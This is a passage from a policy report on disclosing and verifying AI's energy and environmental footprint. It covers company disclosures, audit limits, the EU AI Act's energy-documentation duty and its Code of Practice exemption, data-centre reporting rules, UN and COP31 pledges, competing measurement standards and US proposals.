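Past disclosures offer some evidence on whether publishing data harms companies. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives electricity use by site back to 2020. Over those years the company's use grew from 7.2 to 18.4 terawatt-hours, so publication didn't stop it from finding sites and power. It may have paid more for some of them, but outsiders couldn't see that. Google still advertises its Gemini results on its sustainability pages, so publishing them probably did it little harm. Microsoft's list is too recent to judge.

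Companies also omit data for reasons other than secrecy. Google left out indirect water use, the water consumed by power stations to generate its electricity, because it "does not fully control" how they use water, though de Vries-Gao calls this use a direct consequence of Google's electricity demand.

### When two companies hold half the data each

The invented agency owns its server, so it has both the electricity readings and the number of answers. If it rented the server instead, the cloud company would know that the machine and its share of the building used 348 Wh, and the agency would know that it had given 1,000 answers. Neither could calculate the 0.348 Wh per answer without the other's data.

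Large developers have the same problem when they rent computing. Microsoft has hosted OpenAI's models, for example, but its published totals don't separate that work from other customers'. A third company may own the building, as in a colocation data centre, where the operator supplies the space, power and cooling and clients own the equipment. Lenoir, Valdivia and colleagues note in *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* that colocation sites have lighter reporting duties in the European Union.

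Companies record the shared electricity in different categories. Alphabet, Google's parent, puts the building overhead of colocation sites under Scope 3, the category for emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain. Meta moved the overhead of its leased data centres from Scope 3 to Scope 2 in its 2023 accounts. The two companies' Scope 2 emissions are therefore not directly comparable.

A clause in the rental contract could solve much of this by requiring the cloud company to give the developer monthly figures for the metered electricity of its rented machines, along with their location and the PUE. This works best when a developer has whole machines to itself. If several customers share a machine, the cloud company also has to divide the electricity between them and tell the developer how it did so.

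The cloud company may refuse because electricity per machine-hour reveals how efficiently it operates. In that case, both companies could give their data to an auditor, who would divide one number by the other and publish only the result.

### What accountants check now

Assurance, an independent check of a reported figure against the underlying records, is already routine for company emissions. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers Alphabet's emissions, energy and water for 2025. Another Ernst & Young *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025) covers selected figures from Meta for 2024. Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's figures for the year to June 2025.

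All three reviews provide only limited assurance. The accountants mainly question staff, study how the company collects its data and look for numbers that don't make sense. They then state that they know of no material changes that should be made to the figures. Reasonable assurance requires much more testing and ends with a positive opinion that the figures follow the rules in all material respects.

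The reviews also omit the figures that matter most for AI. Deloitte's review excludes Microsoft's new list of locations, and Google's per-prompt results are unverified, although Ernst & Young checks the company's totals.

Reviewers check a company's figures against stated rules, and the company can write some of those rules. Microsoft reports 21.1 million tonnes of emissions under the GHG Protocol and 20.3 million under its own criteria, which give credit for items such as sustainable fuel certificates. Deloitte reviewed the section that contains both totals, so an assured figure can still be the one more favorable to the company.

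### Checking without publishing everything

| Method | What it proves | What it costs | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, such as 0.2–0.4 Wh | nothing alone, but it sets limits that someone can check later | almost nothing | make the range too wide to be useful |
| Ratio, such as litres per kWh | a change in efficiency, if the inputs are sound | little, but readers lose the totals | divide by something that grows faster |
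| Delayed release | no more than the same figure published on time | readers get old data | wait until an inefficient model has retired |
| Pooled total | the size of the group, if the inputs are sound | readers lose the detail | hide a bad site among good ones |
| Regulator's confidential file | that the company has reported | staff to check it, and the public sees little | report carelessly, since outsiders can't spot errors |
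| Auditor with access to meters | that the figure matches the records under stated rules | fees, staff time and secure access | choose a favourable period or boundary |
| Witnessed test | the energy used in that test | specialists' time and machine time | use a smaller model or unusually full servers |

Ranges, ratios, delays and pooling only change how much a company reveals. Someone still has to check the number underneath.

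Ratios are especially easy to misuse. Meta's electricity use per million dollars of revenue fell 15% in 2024, while its total electricity use rose 20%. Both figures are correct, but a company that published only the ratio would appear to be using less electricity.

Delaying disclosure is less of a drawback than it might seem, because annual reports are already late. Microsoft published its figures by location more than a year after the period they cover. A similar delay for energy per answer would keep information about a current model from rivals, and researchers could still study trends. The delayed figures would be of little help to buyers, because energy per answer changes so quickly.

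Alphabet pools the emissions from its capital goods, such as servers and buildings, with those from customers' use of its products, "for business confidentiality purposes". It also says that product use isn't a material part of its supply-chain emissions, so readers know that most of the 9.0 million tonnes comes from capital goods, but not the exact split. AI developers could pool their electricity figures in the same way. A pool would need at least three members, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

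Reporting to a regulator in confidence keeps a company's data from its rivals, but it can leave the public with very little information. The European Union's data-centre database, for example, is subject to confidentiality rules under EU law. Lenoir and colleagues report that the public can see only partial, aggregated data from it, and that they know of no successful request for more. A regulator can at least compare companies privately and investigate odd results, if it has the staff.

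An auditor with access to meters and request logs could confirm the mean energy per answer without publishing total electricity use or traffic. A small sample could be enough. If the auditor compared the records for 60 randomly chosen hours and found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all hours contained one. The company shouldn't choose the hours, and the auditor should check that the list of machines is complete, since leaving out idle ones would understate the energy per answer.

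In a witnessed test, the company would run a fixed set of prompts on its own system while an outsider watched the meters. Unlike AI Energy Score's private test for closed models, this wouldn't rely on the developer's word. A witness would make it harder to swap the model or alter the results, and could make cheating harder still by picking the prompts at random on the day and comparing the answers with those from the public service. Even an honest test shows only how the system performs under test conditions, so it is better for comparing models than for supporting claims about everyday use.

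### What "publicly validated" should require

A figure for an open-weight model should count as publicly validated only once a second team has reproduced it. The first team needs to publish the exact model version, the prompts, the software settings, the hardware and the raw readings. It should also say in advance how close a repeat result has to be to the original, for example within 10% on the same type of accelerator. Making a repeat possible isn't enough, because other teams may never attempt one.

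Outsiders can't repeat a measurement of a closed service, so the requirements have to be different:

1. The company publishes its method, including the unit of work, the equipment counted and the dates.
2. An independent party sees the meter readings and the request logs, including any held by a cloud company.
3. That party gives reasonable assurance on the figure itself, not only on company totals.
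4. The assurance statement is public and names the rules used, which the company hasn't written for itself.
5. The figure has an expiry date, and a major change of model ends it sooner.

These are demanding conditions, and limited assurance would be a sensible first step as long as the figure carries that label. The best-known figures currently fall short:

| Figure | Is the method public? | Outside check | Publicly validated? |
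|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query | no | none stated | no |
| Google, 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt | mostly | none | no |
| Mistral AI, 1.14 g per answer | partly, without the electricity used | two consultancies | no |
| Microsoft, electricity by location | partly | outside Deloitte's review | no |
| ML.ENERGY, open-weight models | yes, with software anyone can run | possible for anyone with the hardware | yes, for each result that a second team reproduces |

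Among companies with closed AI services, Google is the closest to having its energy use per prompt independently checked. It has published a method, and Ernst & Young already reviews energy data for its parent company, Alphabet, so Google and Ernst & Young could add the mean energy per Gemini prompt to next year's review. OpenAI would have to publish a method first.

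## European Union rules on reporting

Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union have had to keep a record of the models' energy use, although they don't have to publish it. The requirement comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A separate law requires operators of large data centres to report their electricity and water use. Those figures cover buildings rather than models, so regulators can't easily connect them to the records kept under the AI Act.

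### What the AI Act requires

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to keep technical documentation up to date. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used, which it must also record.

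The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company that trains a model in Texas must therefore still document it if it places the model on the EU market. Most open-source models are exempt, but the largest are not.

The provider must show the documentation to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, but only if they request it. Companies that build on a model get a shorter list of information, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, which doesn't include energy. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 53* groups these companies with authorities, which could give the impression that both receive the same information. The public gets a summary of the training data and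 nothing about energy.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, though a missing energy figure alone would hardly justify a fine that large.

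The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months for some systems and 12 for others. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force. The energy duty for general-purpose models therefore still applies.

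### An energy figure without a method

Annex XI doesn't define "energy consumption of the model", and published descriptions of the duty differ on what it covers. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes it as covering both training and operation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* mentions only development. *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, refers to a "breakdown" of energy consumption, but a single number would satisfy Annex XI.

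It is unclear whether the energy item covers a model's operation as well as its training. This matters most for popular services, where inference can use more energy than training. The item appears in a list about how the provider developed the model, which suggests that it covers only training. But "consumption of the model" is a strange way to describe training alone.

Even for training, a provider can choose its own measurement boundary. For example, a hypothetical model needs 10^25 operations to train, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer uses Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and a maximum power of 700 watts. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and the data centre has a PUE of 1.2.

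| What the developer counts | Average share of peak speed | Training energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 40% | 4,900 |
| Whole servers and building | 40% | 10,700 |
| Whole servers and building | 30% | 14,300 |

All three estimates could qualify as an "estimated energy consumption" under Annex XI, although the highest is nearly three times the lowest. The calculation also leaves out failed runs and early experiments, which Annex XI doesn't mention.

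The annex doesn't require a carbon figure either. Generating 10,700 MWh would emit about 210 tonnes of CO2 equivalent on a grid at 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 7,500 tonnes at 700 grams. A regulator who has only the energy figure can't tell which is closer to the actual emissions. The annex also doesn't require information on water or the manufacture of the hardware.

Article 53(5) of the Act allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, that sets out how to measure and calculate computing resources and energy so that the results are "comparable and verifiable". This power doesn't cover carbon. Another provision allows the Commission to amend the annex in light of technological developments, but opponents could argue that requiring carbon figures isn't a response to a change in technology.

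### The Code of Practice and its exemption

There is no official method, but providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code with contributions from companies, civil society and academics. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused and so has to show compliance another way.

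The Code includes a Model Documentation Form with four entries on energy:

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Energy used for training | megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures |
| Method for the training figure | a description in its own words |
| Computation used for inference | number of operations in a test task |
| Method for the inference figure | the task and the hardware used |

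The form settles one of the ambiguities in Annex XI by specifying that the energy figure applies to training. It also requires the company to describe its method, so a regulator could at least see why one developer reported 4,900 MWh and another 14,300. But two significant figures imply far more precision than these estimates can have when each company chooses its own boundary.

The inference entry is much less useful because it gives operations instead of watt-hours. As with Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT, the energy needed for a given number of operations depends on how close the chips come to their peak speed. Each company also chooses its own task, so even the operation counts may not be comparable.

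A company can enter "N/A" for the training figure if it can't estimate it because a compute or hardware provider hasn't supplied critical information, and say what kind of information is missing. A developer that rents its computing may have trouble estimating the figure because the cloud company holds the meter readings. Google would find this exemption harder to use for Gemini because it designs its own accelerators and runs its own data centres.

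But a missing meter reading rarely makes an estimate impossible. The developer knows how many machines it rented and for how long, and usually which chip they contained, so it can make a rough estimate from the chip's published maximum power. Outsiders have estimated training emissions for thousands of models from much less information. The exemption would be reasonable for a new chip whose power rating is secret, but even then the chip's owner could supply an upper limit.

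The exemption also weakens the developer's incentive to ask for the data. A developer negotiating a contract worth billions of dollars could insist on monthly meter readings, but it has little reason to use its bargaining power for this if it can enter "N/A" without consequences.

### Lagodinsky's complaint

Within weeks of the Code's publication, the exemption drew an objection from Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reports that he urged the Commission to fix the exemption when it assessed whether the Code was adequate. The Commission approved the Code unchanged a few days later.

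Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, arguing that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, 30 October). The first argument is strong because, when energy consumption is unknown, Annex XI provides for an estimate based on computing resources and doesn't mention leaving the figure out.

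Annex XI requires a figure that is either known or estimated, and the estimate "may" use computing resources. The natural reading is that a provider may choose this way of estimating but must still give a figure. The Commission could reply that "may" allows the method without requiring it, but that would not justify the exemption.

The second argument is slightly overstated, because a voluntary code can't repeal a law, and the AI Office could still demand an estimate from a company that had entered "N/A". But a company that had followed a code approved by the Commission would have a good defence against a fine.

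Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to amend the Code. The complaint also suggested approving the Code through an implementing act, a legal instrument that would have given it general validity across the EU. The Commission's main defence was that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

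The Commission's argument against rewriting the Code is reasonable, since outside experts drafted it and companies signed that text, but it is less convincing as a reason not to assess the exemption. When the Commission approved the Code, the Act required it to assess whether codes of practice covered the Article 53 obligations. Energy documentation is one of those obligations, so a proper assessment had to look at it separately. The Commission could have approved the rest of the Code and stated that "N/A" wasn't enough for the energy entry.

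Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. She asked the Commission to address the complaint about energy reporting and to clarify why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act, and requested a first meeting by 20 March.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy consumption data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). An Ombudsman can't strike out part of the Code or order the Commission to change it, so the exemption stayed in place. The Commission can act on her advice without reopening the Code by using its power under Article 53(5) to set a method. Under the form's terms, companies describe their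 own methods only if the Commission hasn't set one this way.

A delegated act could require developers to use a standard power value for each type of chip whenever they have no meter readings. Developers could then estimate energy use even when a supplier does not provide data.

### The Commission's study and a possible label

The Commission has started work on a method for measuring AI's energy use and emissions. In April 2026 it opened a consultation as part of a study on energy-efficient, low-emission AI (Digital Watch, *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*). AI developers and others could reply until 15 May. The questions covered training, inference, hardware and performance indicators (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*), so the study is much broader than Annex XI.

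The Commission wants to use the study both for a measurement framework under the Act and for the design of a possible AI energy label. These uses require different data. A regulator checking a training figure needs the total megawatt-hours and the method used to obtain them, while a buyer comparing two models needs the energy each uses for the same task and some measure of answer quality.

SCI for AI is an obvious candidate for the method because it already defines a score for a model in use, but the Commission would have to narrow the choices the specification leaves open. A grade alone on the label could hide large differences in energy use, as AI Energy Score's stars can. A European label could avoid this by printing the watt-hours next to the grade.

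A compulsory label would also need a legal basis, and the AI Act doesn't clearly provide one. Article 53 covers documentation for authorities, and a method for completing that documentation wouldn't authorize a requirement to show customers a grade. The EU's existing energy-labelling law covers goods such as refrigerators and televisions, and applying it to a model that runs on someone else's server would probably lead to a legal challenge. The Commission could start with a voluntary label, but developers of inefficient models would have little reason to use it.

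Judging by Anjinho's October appeal, almost five months after the consultation closed, the study had not yet settled these questions. Until the Commission adopts a method, the Code's form is the closest the EU has to a common format for reporting models' energy use.

### Standards and the 2028 report

The other way to reach a common method is through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The Code of Practice is meant to be used until such standards exist.

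The AI Act requires the Commission to request standards on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use, and on the "energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023, many months before legislators had finished the Act, so the request couldn't reflect the final text. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, criticises the Commission for sending it so early.

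The wording could also limit a standard for energy-efficient development to training, leaving out most of the electricity that a popular model uses in service. The standards bodies could interpret development more broadly, to include designing a model that needs less energy to run.

Choices like these have commercial consequences. A standard that leaves out idle machines, for example, will favour companies whose servers have long quiet periods. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency in the development of AI standards, as announced in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). For energy standards, this transparency should include publishing who proposed each measurement boundary and who objected to it.

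The Commission must publish a report by 2 August 2028 on progress with the standards for energy-efficient development, and assess whether further measures, including binding ones, are necessary. The deadline is useful, but it falls three years after providers first had to document their energy use. If the Commission waits until then to set a method, providers will have documented several generations of models with figures that regulators can't compare.

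### What data centres report

The EU's rules for data centres are more specific. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. This threshold is one-twentieth of the 10 megawatts that Jhaveri and Palat suggest for the United States. The European database includes total electricity use, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, water use, renewable energy and reused heat.

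The Commission's totals for data centres in 2025 are 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as Croatia uses, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). The data are incomplete. The Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated that the EU's data centres used 45 to 65 terawatt-hours in 2022, so the reported total is less than half of even that older estimate. Small sites below the threshold account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

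Incomplete reporting also makes trends unreliable. Stanciuc reports increases of 26% in electricity use and 52% in water use in 2024. If more operators reported than in the previous year, the totals would have risen even if each site's use had stayed the same. Dividing the 2025 water total by the electricity total gives about 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, well below the 1.08 litres in Google's Gemini figures. Europe's cooler climate may explain some of this, but the ratio would also be lower if a few operators reported electricity and left out water.

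The public sees only totals for countries and the EU, because a 2024 regulation requires the Commission and governments to keep data on individual sites confidential. Technology companies had lobbied for this on commercial grounds. The directive itself requires governments to make operators publish their data, except where laws on trade secrets and confidentiality protect it. The 2024 regulation in effect extends that exception to all data on individual sites.

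In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, challenged the secrecy with a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information that the EU joined in 2005. The complaint accuses the Commission of building a "wall of silence" around the industry. The convention's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint. The committee isn't a court, so a favourable finding wouldn't cancel the EU regulation, but it would put political pressure on the Commission.

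The convention allows governments to protect commercial secrets, but this protection is weaker for information about emissions. Lighthouse's case would therefore be easiest to make for the exhaust from a site's own generators. A site's electricity use less clearly counts as information about emissions, because the emissions happen at power stations elsewhere. Still, a rule that hides every site's yearly water use goes well beyond what most companies need to protect their secrets, and Meta and Google already publish water figures by site.

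### The A to G label for buildings

On 21 September 2026 the Commission presented a rating scheme for data centres (Euronews, *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use*, 2026). It had consulted on the scheme in April, alongside the questions on AI models (Jones, *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, 2026). Its label will grade sites from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power, and will take effect in summer 2027.

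The scheme builds on the 2024 regulation, which the Commission adopted as a first phase. That regulation was a delegated act, a type of law that the European Parliament or national governments can block but not amend. If the second phase is also a delegated act, anyone who wants the label to show more information will have to persuade the Commission.

Lighthouse objects that the label uses ratios and hides total consumption, calling this "a choice that favors the industry over public interest." Ratios are the right basis for a grade, because a grade based on totals would penalize large sites for their size. But the Commission could print the totals beside the grade. The EU's refrigerator label already shows both an efficiency grade and annual consumption in kilowatt-hours. People who live near a data centre would probably care more about its total consumption than its grade.

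The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards for data centres, with replies due by 14 December 2026. Operators would have to meet a minimum standard, whereas they can ignore a poor grade on a label. But more efficient buildings can save only a limited amount of electricity. In the invented agency's building, cutting the PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 would reduce the electricity for each answer from 0.348 to 0.319 Wh, a saving of 8%. Switching to a model that needs half as much computation could save several times that.

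### Why building data can't give a model's footprint

Even if Lighthouse won and every data centre in Europe had to publish its figures, researchers couldn't use them to calculate the energy behind a chatbot's answer. For example, a hypothetical site might report using 100 gigawatt-hours in a year and serve several customers, one of which runs a chatbot that gives 20 billion answers from there. The site's total wouldn't show how much of that energy the chatbot used.

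| What the chatbot's developer does at the site | Energy per answer (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Uses 10% of the electricity, all for answers | 0.5 |
| Uses 30%, all for answers | 1.5 |
| Uses 30%, half of it for training | 0.75 |

The site would file the same report in all three cases. In practice, researchers also wouldn't know the number of answers, and the developer might split the work between this site and a dozen others.

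The European database also collects data on traffic in and out of each site, but this doesn't help identify AI work. A chat answer is a few kilobytes of text, while an hour of high-definition video can be several gigabytes. A site full of accelerators might send much less data than a video service that uses a fraction of its electricity. In a colocation data centre, the operator may not know which of its tenants' machines run AI.

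The energy directive applies to buildings in the EU, while the AI Act applies to models sold there, even if they were trained elsewhere. If a developer trains a model in Texas and serves European users from Ireland, the training energy belongs in the model's documentation but not in the European data-centre database. The Irish site's report includes the electricity used to answer those users, but only as part of the building's total.

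The AI Office could check a developer's documentation against the data centre's report, at least for sites in the EU, if developers had to report which sites they used, the dates, and their metered electricity use at each site. For an open service, they would also have to report the number of answers and tokens. Training the hypothetical model described earlier with 10,700 MWh over three months would draw an average of about 4.9 megawatts. If the developer claimed to have trained it at a site that averaged only 3 megawatts in the same year, the AI Office would know to ask for the meter readings.

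## Other routes to adoption

Outside the European Union, most efforts to get AI companies to report their footprints rely on persuasion. Axios reported in July 2026 that no law requires companies to disclose many of AI's environmental impacts, and that what they do disclose follows no common standard. The routes differ mainly in who has to act and whether anyone could then force a company to report.

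| Route | Who has to act | What it could oblige anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| UN initiative | the major AI companies | nothing |
| Climate summit pledge | governments and organisations that sign | nothing |
| G7 overview | G7 governments | nothing |
| International standards | standards bodies, then the companies that use them | nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| US federal law | Congress, then federal agencies | large data centres and developers would have to file reports |
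| Procurement | buyers | the supplier would have to report to the buyer |
| Publication rules | journals and conferences | authors would have to report to get published |

### The United Nations and the Antalya pledge

UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) proposed the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative on 23 June in *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week*. He called on every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, and to commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) traces the idea to a report its water institute published that month, and lists comparable figures across companies as one of the initiative's aims.

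Guterres's request is too loose to achieve that aim. He specified no unit of work, measurement boundary or reporting format, and the 2030 deadline applies only to renewable power. He also didn't ask for electricity use, so a company could publish a carbon total that nobody can convert back into energy, as Mistral AI did. The demand for land figures is new, since neither Mistral AI nor Google included land in its published analysis.

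Guterres repeated the call in July, but no company is known to have joined. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the initiative will soon need another sponsor. In the June speech he also said that "voluntary action is no longer enough" on methane and urged governments to set a standard for oil and gas producers, but he made no similar demand of them on AI.

Türkiye hosted the UN's annual climate summit, COP31, and launched a separate pledge there on 16 November with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* lists the earlier agreements it builds on, and Guterres's initiative isn't among them. Signatories promise action in four areas, including assessing and reporting the environmental impacts of AI. The pledge is voluntary and creates "no new obligations".

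Governments that sign can also choose optional commitments from an annex. One only commits them to "progressively request" energy and environmental data from AI providers, who could refuse without consequence. Another is to start publishing a national inventory of the digital sector's energy use and emissions, with AI added later.

The pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Nine came from countries, mostly small ones apart from South Korea, and Alibaba was the only large technology company to endorse it. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Amazon declined to discuss the pledge but mentioned a new target to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Its emissions from electricity would still rise if its electricity use grew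 to more than about 2.9 times the 2019 level. Outsiders can't check whether that happens, because Amazon doesn't publish its electricity use.

Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026) reports a slightly different count, given by Türkiye's industry minister, of 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments. That is more than three commitments per signatory on average, but signatories choose their own, so the number is weak evidence of how demanding the commitments are.

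ITU (2026) said in its launch statement that yearly tracking at the climate summits until 2030 would ensure accountability, but the pledge only invites signatories to take stock of their collective progress. Before the summit, the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, welcomed the pledge's direction in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) but objected that it lacked accountability mechanisms. The institute called for mandatory disclosure of AI companies' energy and water use.

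The pledge stays open until COP32 in late 2027, so more companies may sign, and they face some pressure to do so. In *‘It is time to come clean’*, St. John (2026) reports growing demands for standardised reporting from governments and from communities near data centres. At the launch, UN climate chief Simon Stiell warned that AI companies' licence to operate was "already on thin ice" in many countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Framework launched to 'make AI part of the climate solution'* (2026).

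More signatures wouldn't necessarily produce more data. A similar declaration at COP29 in 2024 drew about 1,000 endorsements, and Google took part in the talks, according to TM Forum's *Telcos in spotlight as COP29 tackles tech's climate impact*. Two years later, the largest companies still don't report AI's footprint separately. ITU said at the time that it was working on a public database of technology companies' emissions. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* mentions a draft standard and a pilot project for a database of the digital sector. Such a database would make company totals easier to find but wouldn't show how much energy any one model uses.

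### The G7's list of tools

In November 2025, under Canada's presidency, G7 governments asked for an overview of measurement methods. The French presidency published it on 29 May 2026. It lists 13 entries, including standards, measuring tools and the studies by Google and Mistral AI, and describes what each one covers.

The overview is a useful catalogue, but it doesn't recommend any of the 13, so two companies could choose different methods from it and publish figures that can't be compared. It also needs editing. The entry for an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) report on environmental sustainability lists accuracy, error rates and fairness as indicators, none of which measures an environmental impact.

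The planned follow-up is modest, with new initiatives going into the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The G7 could do more by agreeing on a few fields that must be reported under every method, which wouldn't require its members to choose one method over the others.

### Rival standards

At least five organisations have published or are drafting documents on how to measure AI's footprint. ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) is a technical report that gives background for later standards. ITU went further in February 2026 with guidelines for assessing an AI system over its whole life cycle. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, has a closely related text, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), which the G7 overview lists with the ITU guidelines as one entry.

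The engineers' association IEEE has two overlapping projects under different committees. Its *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems* covers training and inference, and includes a way to separate AI work from other computing in a data centre. Its *Standard for Assessment Method for Carbon Emission Measurement* covers only the carbon from training. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting another method, *prEN 18287*. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, describes its SCI for AI as the first consensus-based standard to make AI's carbon footprint comparable.

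| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | published mid-2025 | overview of impacts and possible metrics |
| ITU-T L.1801 | published February 2026 | full life cycle, training and inference |
| ETSI ES 204 135 | final draft, April 2026 | as for ITU-T L.1801 |
| IEEE P7100 | in development since June 2024 | energy, carbon, water, materials, computing efficiency |
| IEEE P3584 | in development since September 2025 | carbon from training |
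| CEN/CENELEC prEN 18287 | draft | calculation method and reporting guidelines |
| SCI for AI | ratified December 2025 | carbon per unit of work |

These documents can give different results for the same system. SCI for AI puts training in a separate score for the model's developer, so the invented agency could leave training out and report about 0.13 grams per answer on the German grid, before adding items such as users' devices. A full life-cycle assessment would add a share of the training emissions. IEEE's training standard wouldn't apply to the agency, because the agency only runs the model.

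The Coalition for Sustainable AI is trying to prevent such conflicts. Its work, led by France's environment ministry, began in October 2024 and brings together experts from ISO, ITU and IEEE. Its *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) recommends assessing the whole life cycle, including the earlier models on which the current one was built. It also recommends that companies report the footprint of training and use, both as a yearly total and per unit of work. Accountants need the total, while the per-unit figure would help buyers compare systems.

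The coalition can't make any standards body follow this advice, although some people work with both the coalition and a standards body. Arti Garg, for example, chairs the working group on IEEE's broader standard and contributed to the 2026 paper. The coalition also warns that few experts know both AI and environmental assessment, so each new committee draws on the same small group.

Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that all companies building data centres should disclose their footprints and that Amazon would "love to see one holistic interoperable standard". A single standard is a reasonable request, because a company that works in dozens of countries might otherwise have to report the same electricity use in several incompatible ways. But Amazon could publish its total electricity use without waiting for a common standard.

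A single standard isn't strictly necessary. Each company could fill in one record of its electricity use, equipment and work done, and software could use that record to calculate a score under each method.

A bigger risk is that companies ignore all of the standards. The Coalition for Sustainable AI lists possible reasons, including industry reluctance, cost, difficulty collecting data and lack of enforcement. Standards can also arrive too late. IEEE approved its broader project in June 2024 and still lists it as in development. Developers have replaced their leading models several times since that approval.

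### The United States

American proposals would have federal agencies write a common method. In January 2024, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, proposed in *Develop Energy Transparency Standards for AI Models* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with the Department of Energy on a recommended method for assessing training and inference energy. It suggested that this might include benchmark tests on specified hardware. AI Energy Score launched a similar test for inference a year later, without government involvement. It has struggled to attract closed models, and a recommended method from NIST would have the same problem because companies could decline to take part.

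Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in early 2024. The bill would have required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study AI's footprint and NIST to set up a voluntary reporting system. Congress didn't pass it before the session ended in January 2025.

An executive order of January 2025 was more ambitious, telling the Department of Energy to draft reporting requirements for AI data centres that covered embodied carbon, water and waste heat. Jhaveri and Palat, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025, took the order as a sign that the government was willing to act. President Trump revoked the order in July.

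Jhaveri and Palat set out a fuller plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory reporting. The Department of Energy and NIST would lead a group of agencies, which would have 12 months to draft the framework and template. The voluntary stage would last six months. Small start-ups might be able to report through their cloud providers.

One of the plan's models is the EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme, which covers facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. A data centre that buys its power from the grid emits very little on site, so it would rarely reach that limit. This is a good reason to set the threshold in megawatts, as the memo suggests. But a site with its own gas plant, emitting 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, would pass 25,000 tonnes with an average draw of only about 4.5 megawatts.

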